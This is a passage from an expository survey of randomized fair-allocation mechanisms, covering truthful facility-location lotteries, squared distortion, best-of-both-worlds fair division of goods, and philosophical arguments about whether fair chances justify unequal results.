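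In general, the average longest trip is 3/2 + α times the best possible and its standard deviation is 1/2 − α times the best possible, so the two add up to twice the best possible. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no truthful rule can guarantee a smaller sum. If a truthful rule's average is never above 3/2 + α times the best possible, its standard deviation must be at least 1/2 − α times the best possible for some population.

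The proof builds on the leakage lemma. With two homes at −1 and 1, the smallest possible longest trip is 1, and the actual longest trip is 1 + Z, where Z is the library's distance from 0. The lemma gives a pair of homes for which draws next to the homes or beyond them contribute about 1/2 or more to the average of Z. If that average is 1/2 + α, the variance is smallest when the library is exactly at a home half the time and at a single distance from the middle otherwise. That distance must be 2α to give the right average. Z is then equally likely to be 1 or 2α, so its standard deviation is half the difference, 1/2 − α. The library's location varies in the same way under the Generalised Left-Right-Middle rule.

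The theorem concerns the worst case, so a rule can still do better in a particular town. Always building at 0.5 gives the ten-person road the best possible longest trip with no variance, but it works badly for people who live far from 0.5.

### When less variance is worse

At α = 1/2, the inner points reach the outermost homes and the rule becomes Left-Right, which builds at one end of the town in every draw. Judged by variance, this is the safest rule in the family, although its longest trip is always twice as long as necessary.

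It is also worse in a stronger sense. Suppose the town numbers the four locations from left to right and draws a ticket from 1 to 4. Tickets 1 and 4 give the same result for every α. With tickets 2 and 3, the longest trip is as short as possible when α is 0 and gets longer as α grows. Increasing α therefore never shortens the longest trip, whichever ticket is drawn. The variance falls only because the results of tickets 2 and 3 move closer to those of tickets 1 and 4.

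One lottery stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to meet every target. Procaccia and colleagues point out that the higher-variance members of their family dominate the lower-variance ones, which they call "curious — perhaps even troubling". A council that dislikes long trips should therefore prefer α = 0, however cautious it is. They respond that higher variance doesn't always bring dominance, since for other pairs of rules neither dominates the other. They also present the family mainly as a proof of how good the trade-off can be, rather than as something a cautious designer would necessarily want to use.

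The residents have no reason to want the lower variance either. As α grows, people at the two ends keep the same expected distance but face a wider spread of outcomes, as the last column of the table shows. For someone who lives at 0.5, the expected distance rises from 0.25 to 0.5. The variance that falls is that of the longest trip. Under Left-Right the length of that trip is certain, but the draw still decides who makes it, so the variance doesn't measure how much luck matters to each person.

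*Low-Risk Mechanisms for the Kidney Exchange Game* (2015) measures risk from the participants' side instead. Participants in this exchange pool their patients and donors to find more matches. Under an earlier mechanism, the variance of one participant's benefit could grow with the square of the pool's size. The paper's mechanism reduces that variance to just over 2 while keeping everyone's expected benefit the same, which a participant who dislikes risk would welcome. Moving the library's inner points outwards also keeps the expected distance the same for people at the ends, but it increases their risk.

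Procaccia and colleagues also consider why the designer in their model dislikes risk while the residents do not. They answer that the two attitudes are separate questions, and that changing the residents' attitudes would change which rules are truthful. In their family of rules, if hardship grows with the square of the distance, a resident can gain from a small exaggeration under every member with α below 1/2, as under Left-Right-Middle. Only Left-Right remains truthful, and this advantage does not come from its zero variance.

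The same pattern appears with more than one library. The best known truthful rule for minimising the longest trip to the nearest facility is Fotakis and Tzamos's Equal Cost mechanism. It covers all the homes with the shortest possible equal intervals, one per facility. A coin toss decides which end of the first interval gets a facility, and the choice of end then alternates from one interval to the next. If people live at 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1 and the town can afford two libraries, the libraries go either to 0 and 1 or to 0.2 and 0.8. The longest trip is 0.2 in both cases, so its variance is zero, but libraries at 0.1 and 0.9 would halve that distance.

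If the town cares about total distance instead, variance is hard to control. One truthful lottery for two libraries puts the first at a random resident's home, then chooses the second home with probability proportional to its distance from the first. Its expected total distance is at most four times the optimum. Always building at the two outermost homes eliminates the variance, but the worst-case ratio of its total distance to the optimum grows with the population. Procaccia and colleagues prove that if truthful rules always build at two different reported homes, no family of them can move continuously from a bounded ratio to zero variance with the variance falling all the way. Using the outermost homes more often therefore cannot steadily reduce the variance for every population.

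Variance measures how predictable the longest trip is, and a predictable trip can still be long. A dictatorship, which always builds at the same resident's home, has zero variance even if that resident lives at the end of the road. A council that wants to avoid unfair draws would have to limit how long the longest trip can be in any draw. Lower variance is useful only if the average longest trip does not increase.

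### Squared distortion

*Random Dictators with a Random Referee* (Fain, Goel and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by averaging the square of the cost itself, so making a good draw worse can never improve the score. In its voting model, voters and alternatives are points in a space, each voter's cost is their distance from the winner, and the rule uses only voters' rankings of the alternatives. The distortion of a rule is its average total cost divided by the lowest possible total cost, for the worst arrangement of voters and alternatives. The squared distortion is calculated the same way, except that the ratio in each draw is squared before averaging.

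Squaring gives much more weight to rare but very bad draws. Suppose nine people live at 0 and one at 1, and the town picks a random person's home as the location. The best location is 0, where the total distance is 1. With probability 0.1, the town picks the lone person's home and the total is 9.

| People at 0 and at 1 | Total-cost ratio if the draw picks the lone person | Average ratio | Average squared ratio |
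|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 9 | 1.8 | 9 |
| 99 and 1 | 99 | 1.98 | 99 |

When one of n people is far from the rest, the average ratio is 2(n − 1)/n, which never exceeds 2, but the average squared ratio is n − 1, which grows without limit. Over all arrangements, random dictatorship has a distortion of 3 for any population size, but its squared distortion has no upper bound as the population grows.

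Fain and colleagues prove that this happens to every rule that uses only voters' top few choices, even if it uses those of every voter. In their example, every voter has different favourites. The rule has no information about which voters are close together, so it must give at least one voter's favourites a probability of 1/n or more. That voter may be the one far from everybody else. The squared distortion therefore grows at least in proportion to the number of alternatives.

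The Random Referee rule reduces the risk of a bad draw by drawing three voters, asking two of them for their favourites, and letting the third choose between the two. An outlier's favourite wins only if the outlier is drawn at least twice. With nine people at 0 and one at 1, this happens 2.8% of the time, and the average squared ratio of total distance to the lowest possible total falls from 9 under random dictatorship to about 3.2. With 99 people at 0, it falls from 99 to about 3.9. The squared distortion is at most 21 for any arrangement of voters. The best comparable bound for a deterministic rule at the time was 25, and that rule needs every voter's full ranking. *Concentration of Distortion* (2020) extends the analysis to higher powers of the ratio, which give bad draws more weight, and works out how much each additional sampled voter helps.

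Fain and colleagues leave truthfulness aside, and Random Referee gives people a reason to lie. Suppose five people live at 0, four at 0.2 and one at 0.6. A referee at 0.2 would choose 0 over 0.6, but 0.39 over 0. The person at 0.6 therefore expects a shorter trip if they name 0.39 as their favourite.

The squared test also measures a draw by the total distance travelled, so it can leave out what a council might mind most. On the road with nine people at 0 and one at 1, always building at 0 has a perfect squared distortion of 1, even though the person at 1 travels the whole road every time. On the original ten-person road, random dictatorship has an average squared ratio of only 1.5, because the total distance is just 1.5 times as large when six people travel the whole way as when four do. The test therefore penalises a win by a lone outlier much more than a win by the smaller of two large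 groups.

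## Dividing goods so that every draw is nearly fair

Ada and Ben have inherited a piano, a desk, a clock and a lamp, and decide to divide them by lottery. The simplest lottery is a coin toss in which the winner takes everything. Before the toss, neither has reason to envy the other, because both have the same chance of the same prize. Afterwards the winner has all four things and the loser has nothing, so the loser's envy is as large as it can be.

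A food bank that gives all its crates to one random charity has the same problem, but it must also give away each crate without knowing what will come next. Ada and Ben can see all the goods at once, so they can keep their equal chances before the draw and still avoid most of the unfairness after it.

| | Piano | Desk | Clock | Lamp | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Ada | 10 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 19 |
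| Value to Ben | 10 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 19 |

The value of several things together is the sum of their separate values, as in most of the research on this problem.

### What counts as fair

Four standards come up repeatedly:

- A division is envy-free if nobody values another person's goods more than their own.
- It is envy-free up to one good if any envy would disappear after removing some single good from the envied person's bundle.
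- A person's proportional share is 1/n of the value they place on all the goods, where n is the number of people.
- A person's maximin share is the most they could be sure of if they had to sort the goods into n bundles and then take the worst one.

No division of the inheritance is envy-free, because whoever does not get the piano gets goods worth at most 9, while the other person has a piano worth 10. The proportional share is 9.5 for both people. The maximin share is 9, because the most even split puts the piano in one bundle and the rest of the goods in the other.

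The first and third standards also apply before the draw, with expected values in place of actual ones. A lottery that is envy-free in this sense is also proportional, because if Ada likes her own chances at least as much as anyone else's, she must expect at least 1/n of the total value.

Freeman, Shah and Vaish (2020), in *Best of Both Worlds*, ask whether a lottery can be envy-free before the draw while every division it can select is envy-free up to one good. Taking turns comes close. If people pick one good at a time in a repeating order, the result is always envy-free up to one good, and drawing the order at random gives everybody at least their proportional share in expectation. But a random order can still leave envy before the draw. Suppose one person values three goods at 1.1, 1 and 0.6, a second at 0.6, 1.1 and 1, and a third at 1.1, 0.6 and 1. The second person gets the second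 good in five of the six possible orders and the third good in the other. The first person values those chances at 0.93 and their own at 0.92.

### Eating the goods

A procedure that economists call probabilistic serial does better. Imagine that the goods are food and that everyone eats at a speed of one good per hour, always from their favourite among the goods that are left. The fraction of a good that a person eats becomes their probability of receiving it. Ada and Ben would eat as follows:

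1. Both start with the piano and finish it after half an hour, so each has eaten half.
2. Ada moves on to the desk and Ben to the clock. Each eats alone for an hour.
3. Only the lamp is left. They share it and finish after another half-hour.

Ada therefore gets the desk for certain and has an even chance of the piano and of the lamp, for an expected value of 5 + 4 + 1 = 10. She values Ben's chances at 5 + 3 + 1 = 9. Ben likewise values his own chances at 10 and Ada's at 9. Nobody can envy anyone else's chances under this procedure, because everyone is always eating their favourite of the remaining goods.

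These probabilities do not determine which goods are allocated together. In one lottery that fits them, half the time Ada gets the piano, desk and lamp, and Ben gets the clock. The other half, Ben gets the piano, clock and lamp, and Ada gets the desk. The first division is not envy-free up to one good, because Ben values the clock at 4 but would value Ada's goods at 5 even without the piano.

Aziz's *Simultaneously Achieving Ex-ante and Ex-post Fairness* avoids such draws by treating each person's first and second hours of eating as separate eaters and giving each eater exactly one good.

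| | Piano | Desk | Clock | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, first hour | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ada, second hour | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Ben, first hour | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Ben, second hour | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Every row and every column adds up to 1. By a theorem of Birkhoff, any table like this is a weighted average of tables that contain only zeros and ones, each of which matches every row with one good. To find them, choose any matching that uses only positive entries, subtract as much of it as possible, and repeat with what is left. If Ada's first hour brings her the piano, Ben's first hour must bring the clock, his second the lamp, and Ada's second the desk. This matching has a weight of 1/2, and subtracting it leaves exactly one other:

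- With probability 1/2, Ada gets the piano and desk, and Ben gets the clock and lamp.
- With probability 1/2, Ada gets the desk and lamp, and Ben gets the piano and clock.

In both draws, the person without the piano values their own goods at 6 and the other person's at 13, or 3 if the piano is removed. Each draw is therefore envy-free up to one good.

The method works for any number of people and goods, with worthless dummy goods to fill any gaps. Any good that somebody receives for their second hour was still available throughout the first hour, so Ada spent that hour eating goods she liked at least as much. Her first good is therefore worth at least as much to her as anybody else's second good, her second at least as much as anybody else's third, and so on. This means she values her own bundle at least as much as anybody else's bundle without its first good.

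Freeman and colleagues had already achieved both guarantees by drawing lots after every hour, handing out the goods allocated in that draw and starting again with the rest. For Ada and Ben this is slightly wasteful. Ada prefers the desk and Ben the clock, but in some draws Ada gets the clock and in others Ben gets the desk, so each expects 9.75 instead of 10.

The eating procedure assumes honest rankings. Suppose Ben liked the desk best, then the clock and the lamp, and the piano least. If Ada were honest, she would eat the piano while Ben ate the desk, and her expected value would be 12.5. If she pretended to like the desk best, she would get half of it and still receive the whole piano afterwards, raising her expected value to 13.

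### Conflicts with efficiency

A division is efficient if no other division would help someone without hurting anyone. It is fractionally efficient if this holds even against divisions that split goods into parts. Freeman and colleagues prove that in some cases no lottery can be proportional before the draw if every draw must be both envy-free up to one good and fractionally efficient.

Their example has two people and two goods, worth 1 and 2 to the first person and 1 and 3 to the second. Each person must get one good, because someone with nothing would envy a person with both, even after either good was removed. Giving the first person the better good would be inefficient. The first person could instead get the lesser good and half of the better one, which is also worth 2 to them, and the second person would get the other half, which is worth 1.5 to them, instead of the lesser good, which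 is worth 1. So every draw must give the better good to the second person, and the first person always gets 1, although their proportional share is 1.5.

A lottery that is efficient before the draw can select only fractionally efficient divisions, so it cannot combine the two fairness conditions either. Weakening the guarantee for each draw makes this efficiency possible again. Under the weaker guarantee, one person may envy another as long as the envy would disappear if one good were removed from the other person's bundle and one were added to their own.

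Aziz found a second conflict, which involves ordinary efficiency. The eating procedure uses only rankings, so its lottery is envy-free before the draw for all values that fit those rankings. Suppose one person values a large good at 7 and three identical small goods at 1 each, while another values them at 4 and 2 each. Any lottery that is envy-free in this stronger sense must give each person an even chance of the large good. When the second person gets it, the first must get at least two small goods for the draw to be envy-free up to one good. This draw is inefficient, because the first person could trade two small goods for the large one and gain 5 while the second lost nothing. Freeman and colleagues left open whether ordinary envy-freeness before the draw can always be combined with efficient draws that are envy-free up to one good.

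### Guaranteeing value instead of a number of goods

"Up to one good" is a weak guarantee if one good is worth a lot. Babaioff and Frosh (2026), in *Near-Optimal Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness for Few Agents*, illustrate this with diamonds and rocks. Suppose ten people share nine diamonds worth 10 each and ten rocks worth 1 each. If one person takes all the rocks and the others take a diamond each, everybody has goods worth 10 and nobody envies anyone. But the eating procedure gives nobody more than two goods, so whoever goes without a diamond gets at most two rocks, a fifth of their maximin share.

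In *On Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair-Share Allocations*, Babaioff, Ezra and Feige (2022) therefore guarantee a minimum value based on the truncated proportional share, which is the proportional share calculated after capping each good's value at the truncated share itself. For example, if four people divide goods that one of them values at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, this person's proportional share is 5. The truncated share is 4.5, because the capped values 2, 3, 4, 4.5 and 4.5 add up to 18, which is four times 4.5. The maximin share is 4. The truncated share is never smaller than the maximin share and is much easier to compute.

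They prove that there is always a lottery, over at most n divisions, that is proportional in expectation and gives everybody at least half of their truncated share in every draw. No method could guarantee much more than half when the group is large. If ten people share 19 identical goods, each person's truncated share is 1.9 goods, but somebody gets at most one good, which is about 53% of that share. With two people and three identical goods, the limit is two-thirds.

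Guaranteeing everyone a minimum value does not prevent envy, however. Under a guarantee of half the maximin share, two people could divide four identical goods three to one, even though they could have two each. Such a guarantee is also incompatible with efficiency before the draw, because for some sets of values, every draw of every efficient lottery leaves somebody with barely 1/n of their maximin share.

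For Ada and Ben, the eating procedure and a plain coin toss over the most even split compare as follows:

| Lottery | Each person's expected value | Least that a person can get |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 9.5 | 0 |
| Eating procedure | 10 | 6 |
| Coin toss for the piano, loser takes the rest | 9.5 | 9 |

The coin toss for the piano gives Ada and Ben each their full maximin share in every draw. The eating procedure has a higher average value because it accounts for Ada's preference for the desk and Ben's for the clock, but its unlucky draws are worse.

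### Stronger guarantees for each draw

The coin toss for the piano also meets a stricter standard, envy-freeness up to any good (EFX), which requires that envy disappear whichever good one removes from the other person's bundle, even the least valuable. Giving Ada the piano and desk and Ben the other two goods fails this standard, because removing the desk still leaves Ada a piano worth 10, while Ben's goods are worth 6. In Quanta Magazine's *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It's an Unfair World* (2026), Ioannis Caragiannis of Aarhus University calls EFX the "closest to fairness" of the properties researchers have.

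*Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair Allocation of Indivisible and Mixed Goods* (Bu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a fast method for two people that is envy-free before the draw and EFX in every draw. In essence, a coin toss decides which person divides the goods into two bundles and which one chooses. The divider may end up with the slightly worse bundle, so the method adjusts the two ways of dividing until each person loses no more as the divider than they gain as the chooser. If both people's values add up to the same total, as Ada's and Ben's do, there is also a lottery that gives them equal expected values and is envy-free up to one good in every draw, according to *Simultaneous Envy and Equitability Guarantees* (2026).

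With three people, for some values no division gives everyone their maximin share, and no method can guarantee everyone more than 39/40 of it. Babaioff and Frosh prove that a lottery over at most six divisions can be proportional before the draw and give everyone at least 9/10 of their maximin share in every draw. The best earlier lottery of this kind guaranteed one half. In each draw of their lottery, at most one person gets less than their full maximin share, and removing any single good from another person's bundle would end their envy of it.

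A lottery over EFX divisions requires that at least one such division exists. Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026), in *EFX Need Not Exist*, found a case with three people and eight goods in which none exists. Some goods in their example overlap, so a good adds less value to a bundle that already contains something similar. Three people can always reach an EFX division of seven or fewer goods, and they can do so with any number of goods if they leave at most one good unassigned. When a bundle's value is the sum of the values of its goods, an EFX division always exists for three people, but the question is open for four or more.

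Kavitha, Panchapakesan and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees with Fairer Endings*, study people who would rather have their favourite good than all the others together, their second favourite than everything below it, and so on. EFX divisions always exist for such people. Their lottery selects only divisions that are both EFX and efficient, and gives each person an expected value of at least 9/10 of what they would expect from anyone else's chances. For groups of twenty or more, the fraction rises above 9/10 and approaches 1 as the group grows. They also prove that no lottery can combine EFX in every draw with the stronger envy-freeness that the eating procedure achieves before the draw.

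### Minimising variance does not work

The winner-takes-all lottery is risky for both people, so choosing the least risky lottery might give a fair one. Babaioff and Grofman (2026) test this idea in *On Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness via Sum-of-Variances Minimization*. Among the lotteries that are proportional before the draw, they pick the one that minimises the sum of the variances of the value each person receives.

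If everyone has the same values, every draw of such a lottery is EFX. The sum of the variances is then the average squared distance between the values people receive and an equal split, so the lottery selects only the divisions closest to equality. If a division were not EFX, moving one good from a larger bundle to the smallest would bring it closer to equality.

When people's values differ, the idea fails even with two people and two goods. Suppose the goods are worth 4 and 96 to the first person and 38 and 62 to the second.

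| Lottery | Variance for the first person | Variance for the second person | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for the better good, loser takes the other | 2,116 | 144 | 2,260 |
| Better good to the first person and the other to the second (25/31), or both to the second (6/31) | 1,439 | 600 | 2,039 |

The second lottery is proportional and has the smallest possible sum, but it gives the first person nothing about 19% of the time. Minimising the largest individual variance fails in the same example. The variance is low here because one division is very likely, but the remaining draws can be as unfair as those of the winner-takes-all lottery.

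### Truthful lotteries over goods

Deterministic truthful rules do badly with goods too. One such rule lets the first person pick a single good and gives the rest to the second. If there are twenty equally valuable goods, the first person gets a tenth of their maximin share. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (Ma, Tao and Wang, 2026) cites a proof that no deterministic truthful rule can guarantee two people more than this rule does, and the same limit applies to the draws of a universally truthful lottery.

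Lotteries that are truthful in expectation can do much better. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* (Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag, 2026) starts from a truthful but very uneven rule, in which people each pick one good in turn and the last person also takes everything left over. Drawing the starting point at random gives everyone the same chance of being last. The paper then replaces this rule with a lottery that keeps each person's probability of receiving each good unchanged but makes the draws much more even. Since a person's expected value depends only on these probabilities, nobody who cares only about expected value has a new reason to lie.

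For two people, this approach guarantees two-thirds of the truncated share in every draw, the most that any method can guarantee. For n people, the guarantee is 1/(H + 2), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1). This is about 21% for ten people and shrinks slowly as the group grows. The rule uses only people's rankings of the goods, and no method limited to rankings can guarantee ten people more than about 34% of the maximin share, even if everybody is honest.

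Ma and colleagues found a rule whose guarantee does not shrink. Each person nominates the n − 1 goods they value most, and their probability of receiving a good is

1/n + (1/n if they nominated it) − (number of others who nominated it) / (n(n − 1)).

People control only their own bonus, which is worth most on the goods they really value most, so they do best by reporting honestly. Ada and Ben would each nominate the piano and have a probability of 1/2 of receiving each of the four goods. If Ben nominated the clock instead, Ada would be certain to get the piano and Ben the clock. A second step uses the reported values to build a lottery with these probabilities that is envy-free before the draw and gives everybody at least 1/6 of their truncated share in every draw. This guarantee is lower than the earlier rule's for groups of up to 31 people and higher for larger groups.

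| Method | People | Before the draw | In every draw | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aziz; Freeman and colleagues | Any number | Envy-free | Envy-free up to one good | Honesty assumed |
| Babaioff, Ezra and Feige | Any number | Proportional | 1/2 of truncated share | Honesty assumed |
| Bu and colleagues | Two | Envy-free | Envy-free up to any good | Honesty assumed |
| Babaioff and Frosh | Three | Proportional | 9/10 of maximin share | Honesty assumed |
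| Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag | Two | Envy-free | 2/3 of truncated share | Truthful in expectation |
| Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag | Any number | Proportional | 1/(H + 2) of truncated share | Truthful in expectation |
| Ma and colleagues | Any number | Envy-free | 1/6 of truncated share | Truthful in expectation |

### When the goods are the gamble

Sometimes the rule involves no chance, but nobody knows what the goods are worth. In *Fair Division of Lotteries*, Igarashi and Oh (2026) describe two fishers who must divide three fishing grounds. Tina wants only tuna, and Sam wants only salmon. Two of the grounds yield 5 tons of each fish. The third is unexplored. It holds 1,000 tons of tuna with probability 0.01 and otherwise none, and the same odds apply independently to salmon.

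If Tina takes both known grounds and Sam takes the unexplored one, each expects 10 tons, so the division is envy-free before anyone explores the third ground. Afterwards, Sam will envy Tina unless the third ground contains salmon, and Tina will envy Sam if it contains tuna, so the division remains envy-free with probability 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Suppose instead that each takes one known ground and Sam also takes the unexplored one. Tina then expects 5 tons from her own ground but would expect 15 from Sam's two, so she envies him at first. After they explore the third ground, she envies him only if it contains tuna, so the division is envy-free with probability 0.99.

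The paper contrasts this with lotteries over divisions, in which people know the values and the rule draws the result. The two kinds of chance can also be combined. If a coin toss decided who got the unexplored ground in addition to a known one, each fisher would expect 10 tons, and the division would still be envy-free with probability 0.99.

The conflict in this example depends on the extreme odds. Igarashi and Oh consider catches that follow Poisson distributions, a common model for counts such as the number of fish caught in a day. They prove that if each ground has the same distribution for both kinds of fish, a division that is envy-free on average also has the highest possible probability of being envy-free afterwards.

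### One good, several goods and one library

The expected value of a lottery over several goods depends only on the probability of getting each good. Ada and Ben each have a probability of 1/2 of getting each good under both the winner-takes-all lottery and the coin toss for the piano. People who care only about expected value are indifferent between the two, so a designer can choose the one with the more even draws.

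When two people have only a piano to divide, one of them gets nothing, even if each has an even chance of getting it. The guarantees still hold, but trivially, because removing the piano eliminates the envy and each person's maximin share is zero. A set of goods with one dominant item is almost as bad. If the piano were worth 100, giving it to one person and everything else to the other would be EFX and give both their maximin shares, even though the other goods are worth only 9 in total.

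The library on the ten-person road is also indivisible, but it can go between the two groups. A town that knew where everybody lived could build it at 0.4, but the town has to rely on what residents report, and they can gain by exaggerating. Ada and Ben would need a lottery for the piano even if they knew each other's values exactly, because nobody can split it.

A designer cannot get around the second obstacle by rearranging the draws, because a resident's expected distance depends on more than the library's average location. If Y is the library's random location, a resident at x expects to travel E|Y − x|. As x moves along the road, this distance changes at a rate of 2P(Y ≤ x) − 1, except at points where the library lands with positive probability. The expected distances from all points on the road therefore determine the whole lottery, so any change to the lottery changes the expected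 distance from some point. With goods, a designer can first choose probabilities that give nobody a reason to lie and decide later how to combine the goods. With the library, choosing expected distances that give nobody a reason to lie also fixes how often it goes to one of the ends. For some pairs of homes, this must be about half the time if the rule never builds outside them.

A committee has several seats, so a lottery over committees offers the same kind of freedom as one over several goods. Bu and colleagues note that researchers have combined guarantees before and after the draw in committee voting and in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on public spending. Suppose ten residents elect a committee of four, with six supporting one list of candidates and four supporting another. The groups' proportional shares are 2.4 and 1.6 seats. A lottery that gives all four seats to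 the larger group with probability 0.6 and to the smaller group with probability 0.4 achieves these shares on average. Another lottery with the same averages gives each group two seats with probability 0.6, and otherwise gives three to the larger group and one to the smaller. In this second lottery, no draw leaves either group more than 0.6 of a seat from its share. With only one seat, the only proportional lottery gives it to the larger group with probability 0.6 and to the smaller group with probability 0.4, as Random Rank does with the library.

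## Does a fair chance make up for an unfair result?

A coin toss for a piano leaves one person without it, just as handing it straight to the other person would. If the toss is fairer, the chance must have been worth something in itself, even to the person who lost. The usual defence of lotteries runs as follows:

1. The people involved have equal claims to the good.
2. No available outcome satisfies all of their claims.
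3. An equal chance of getting the good respects each claim equally.
4. So if the draw is honest, its result wrongs nobody.

The last step also needs an unstated assumption, that whatever treated the claims equally before the draw still settles them afterwards.

### An equal chance of what?

The philosopher John Broome's 1990 paper "Fairness" gives an influential account of claims. In this account, a claim is a reason to give someone a good that one owes to that particular person, and fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When a good is indivisible, a lottery can stand in for proportional satisfaction if each person's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (Sharadin 2016) describes the lottery as a surrogate for satisfying the claims.

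Sharadin defends this view against James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood, who objected that it is almost impossible to work out the right weights. This problem doesn't arise when claims are equal, because nobody has to measure them. But knowing that claims are equal doesn't settle what people should have an equal chance of.

Suppose the town could build only at the two ends of the ten-person road. Under Random Rank, every resident has a 10% chance that their rank decides the result, but the six people at 0 have a 60% chance of a library next door and the four people at 1 have only a 40% chance. Left-Right gives everybody a 50% chance of a library next door. Either rule could be said to give an equal chance, because Random Rank equalises the chance of deciding the result and Left-Right equalises the chance of living next to the library.

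*Kamm on fairness* (Broome, 1998) considers a choice between saving five people and saving one. Broome argues that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that one should save the five without tossing it, because the greater good outweighs fairness. By the same reasoning, Left-Right would be the fair rule for the road, and Random Rank would favour the larger group. The greater good would have less weight here, since building at 0 instead of 1 only cuts the total distance from 6 to 4. Defending the 60% chance requires arguing that claims add up within a group, but not so strongly that the larger group should win with certainty.

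### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

A famous theory in welfare economics implies that drawing lots adds nothing. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, argued that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out one of Harsanyi's routes to a sum of this kind. An impartial observer compares societies without knowing which member they will turn out to be, and treats each possibility as equally likely. The observer would take on that person's preferences as well as their position. If the observer judges gambles by expected utility, and agrees with each person about that person's own situation, the welfare of a lottery p is

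W(p) = (U₁(p) + … + Uₙ(p)) / n,

where Uᵢ(p) is person i's expected utility.

Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and getting it is worth 1 to a patient and not getting it is worth 0. If the doctor gives it to the first patient, W is (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2. If the doctor tosses a coin, each patient's expected value is 1/2, so W is again 1/2.

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, used a case with this structure as an objection to Harsanyi. The toss seemed strictly better to Diamond because it gives the second person a "fair shake", but no formula like Harsanyi's can rank it higher. The independence axiom of expected utility theory implies that a gamble between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either of them. Diamond accepted the axiom for individuals but not for society, because it doesn't allow the way an outcome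 came about to matter.

One reply keeps the axiom and describes the outcomes more fully. Losing the kidney after a fair toss is then a different outcome from losing it because the doctor chose someone else, and the second may be worse for the patient. If it is, Harsanyi's formula ranks the toss higher. But this makes an outcome's history part of the outcome, and adding enough detail of this kind can make almost any preference fit the axiom.

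Another reply is that lots matter only as protection against bias. A perfectly impartial doctor who chose the first patient would do nothing wrong, but few people can verify that a doctor is impartial. Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, argues that a lottery is fair because it gives people an equal chance as a surrogate for an equal claim, but also that it is better than an auction because it excludes unjust influences. Protection against bias is a reason to draw lots even when chance has already played a part. For example, a hospital could treat whoever arrived first, which is partly a matter of luck, but a deliberate draw is better if someone suspects that the luck was biased.

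A recent model reaches Diamond's conclusion without relying on either reply. In *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024), both individuals and the social planner choose probabilistically, so someone might pick tea 70% of the time. If everybody is at least twice as likely to choose one option as another, the planner must be too. When this holds for all such comparisons, the planner's probability of choosing each option is a weighted average of the individuals' probabilities. If each patient would always choose to get the kidney, a planner who weights them equally must toss a coin.

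In the road example, the same planner would reproduce Random Rank's lottery if each resident would always choose to build at their own home. The equal weights are an extra assumption, because the theorem allows the weights to vary between decisions.

Harsanyi's observer would build the library at 0 rather than draw lots, because the average distance is 0.4 there and 0.48 under the lottery. If hardship grew with the square of the distance, the observer would build at 0.4, for an average hardship of 0.24 instead of the lottery's 0.48. The philosopher John Rawls put people behind a similar "veil of ignorance" but rejected the use of probabilities there, and concluded that one should make the worst position as good as possible. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, not libraries, but his principle would put the library at 0.5. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points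 out that Harsanyi's test treats equals equally before the draw but does nothing to prevent extreme inequality after it, whereas Rawls's test guards against extreme deprivation but ignores how people above the minimum fare.

### When the time of judgement matters

Harsanyi's sum of utilities gives the same answer whether we apply it before or after the uncertainty is resolved. Myerson showed that this is a special property of sums. For example, two farmers share a tank of water. Tomorrow a hot wind will hit one of their farms, and each farm is equally likely to be hit. The full tank is worth 4 to the farmer whose farm is hit and 2 to the other, and the value of a share is proportional to its size.

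| The planner wants to | Share of the tank for the farm with the wind | Value to each farmer after the wind | Value each farmer expects beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalise what the farmers get | 1/3 | 4/3 and 4/3 | 4/3 |
| Equalise what they expect, as high as possible | All of it | 4 and 0 | 2 |
| Maximise the total | All of it | 4 and 0 | 2 |

A planner who cares about the total makes the same plan before and after the wind comes, but one who cares about equality would want to change plans. Beforehand, the best equal plan is to send the whole tank to whichever farm the wind hits. Once the wind has come, that plan leaves one farmer with nothing, so an egalitarian would want to abandon it.

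Myerson's theorem singles out utilitarian rules with a linearity condition, which requires a rule to give the same answer at both of these moments. A second theorem requires only that planning early never make anyone expect less. The farmers' case meets this weaker condition, since both farmers would rather have an expected 2 than a certain 4/3. A rule that meets the weaker condition and also ignores options it would not choose anyway must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. An egalitarian rule equalises gains on some fixed scale.

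A council that cares about equality therefore has to decide when to assess it, whichever egalitarian formula it uses. It can give weight to equality both before and after the lottery.

### A formula that weighs both

The economist Kota Saito built a model of this kind for a person who has a stake in the outcome. Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, describes two brothers who love football and have one ticket to the Super Bowl. The brother who found it can keep it secretly, and feel guilty, or offer to toss a coin for it, and feel envious if he loses. The value of a lottery p to him is

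V(p) = δ U(E[x]) + (1 − δ) E[U(x)],

where x lists what each person gets and δ is between 0 and 1. For two people, his satisfaction with an outcome is

U(x) = x₁ − α max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β max(x₁ − x₂, 0).

He values his own payoff x₁, but loses α for each unit by which his brother is ahead (envy) and β for each unit by which he himself is ahead (guilt). The first part of V applies U to the average payoffs, so it measures equality before the draw, while the second part averages U over the possible results, so it measures equality after the draw. The weight δ sets how much the first part counts relative to the second.

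If a ticket is worth 1, keeping it gives the brother 1 − β. A coin toss gives

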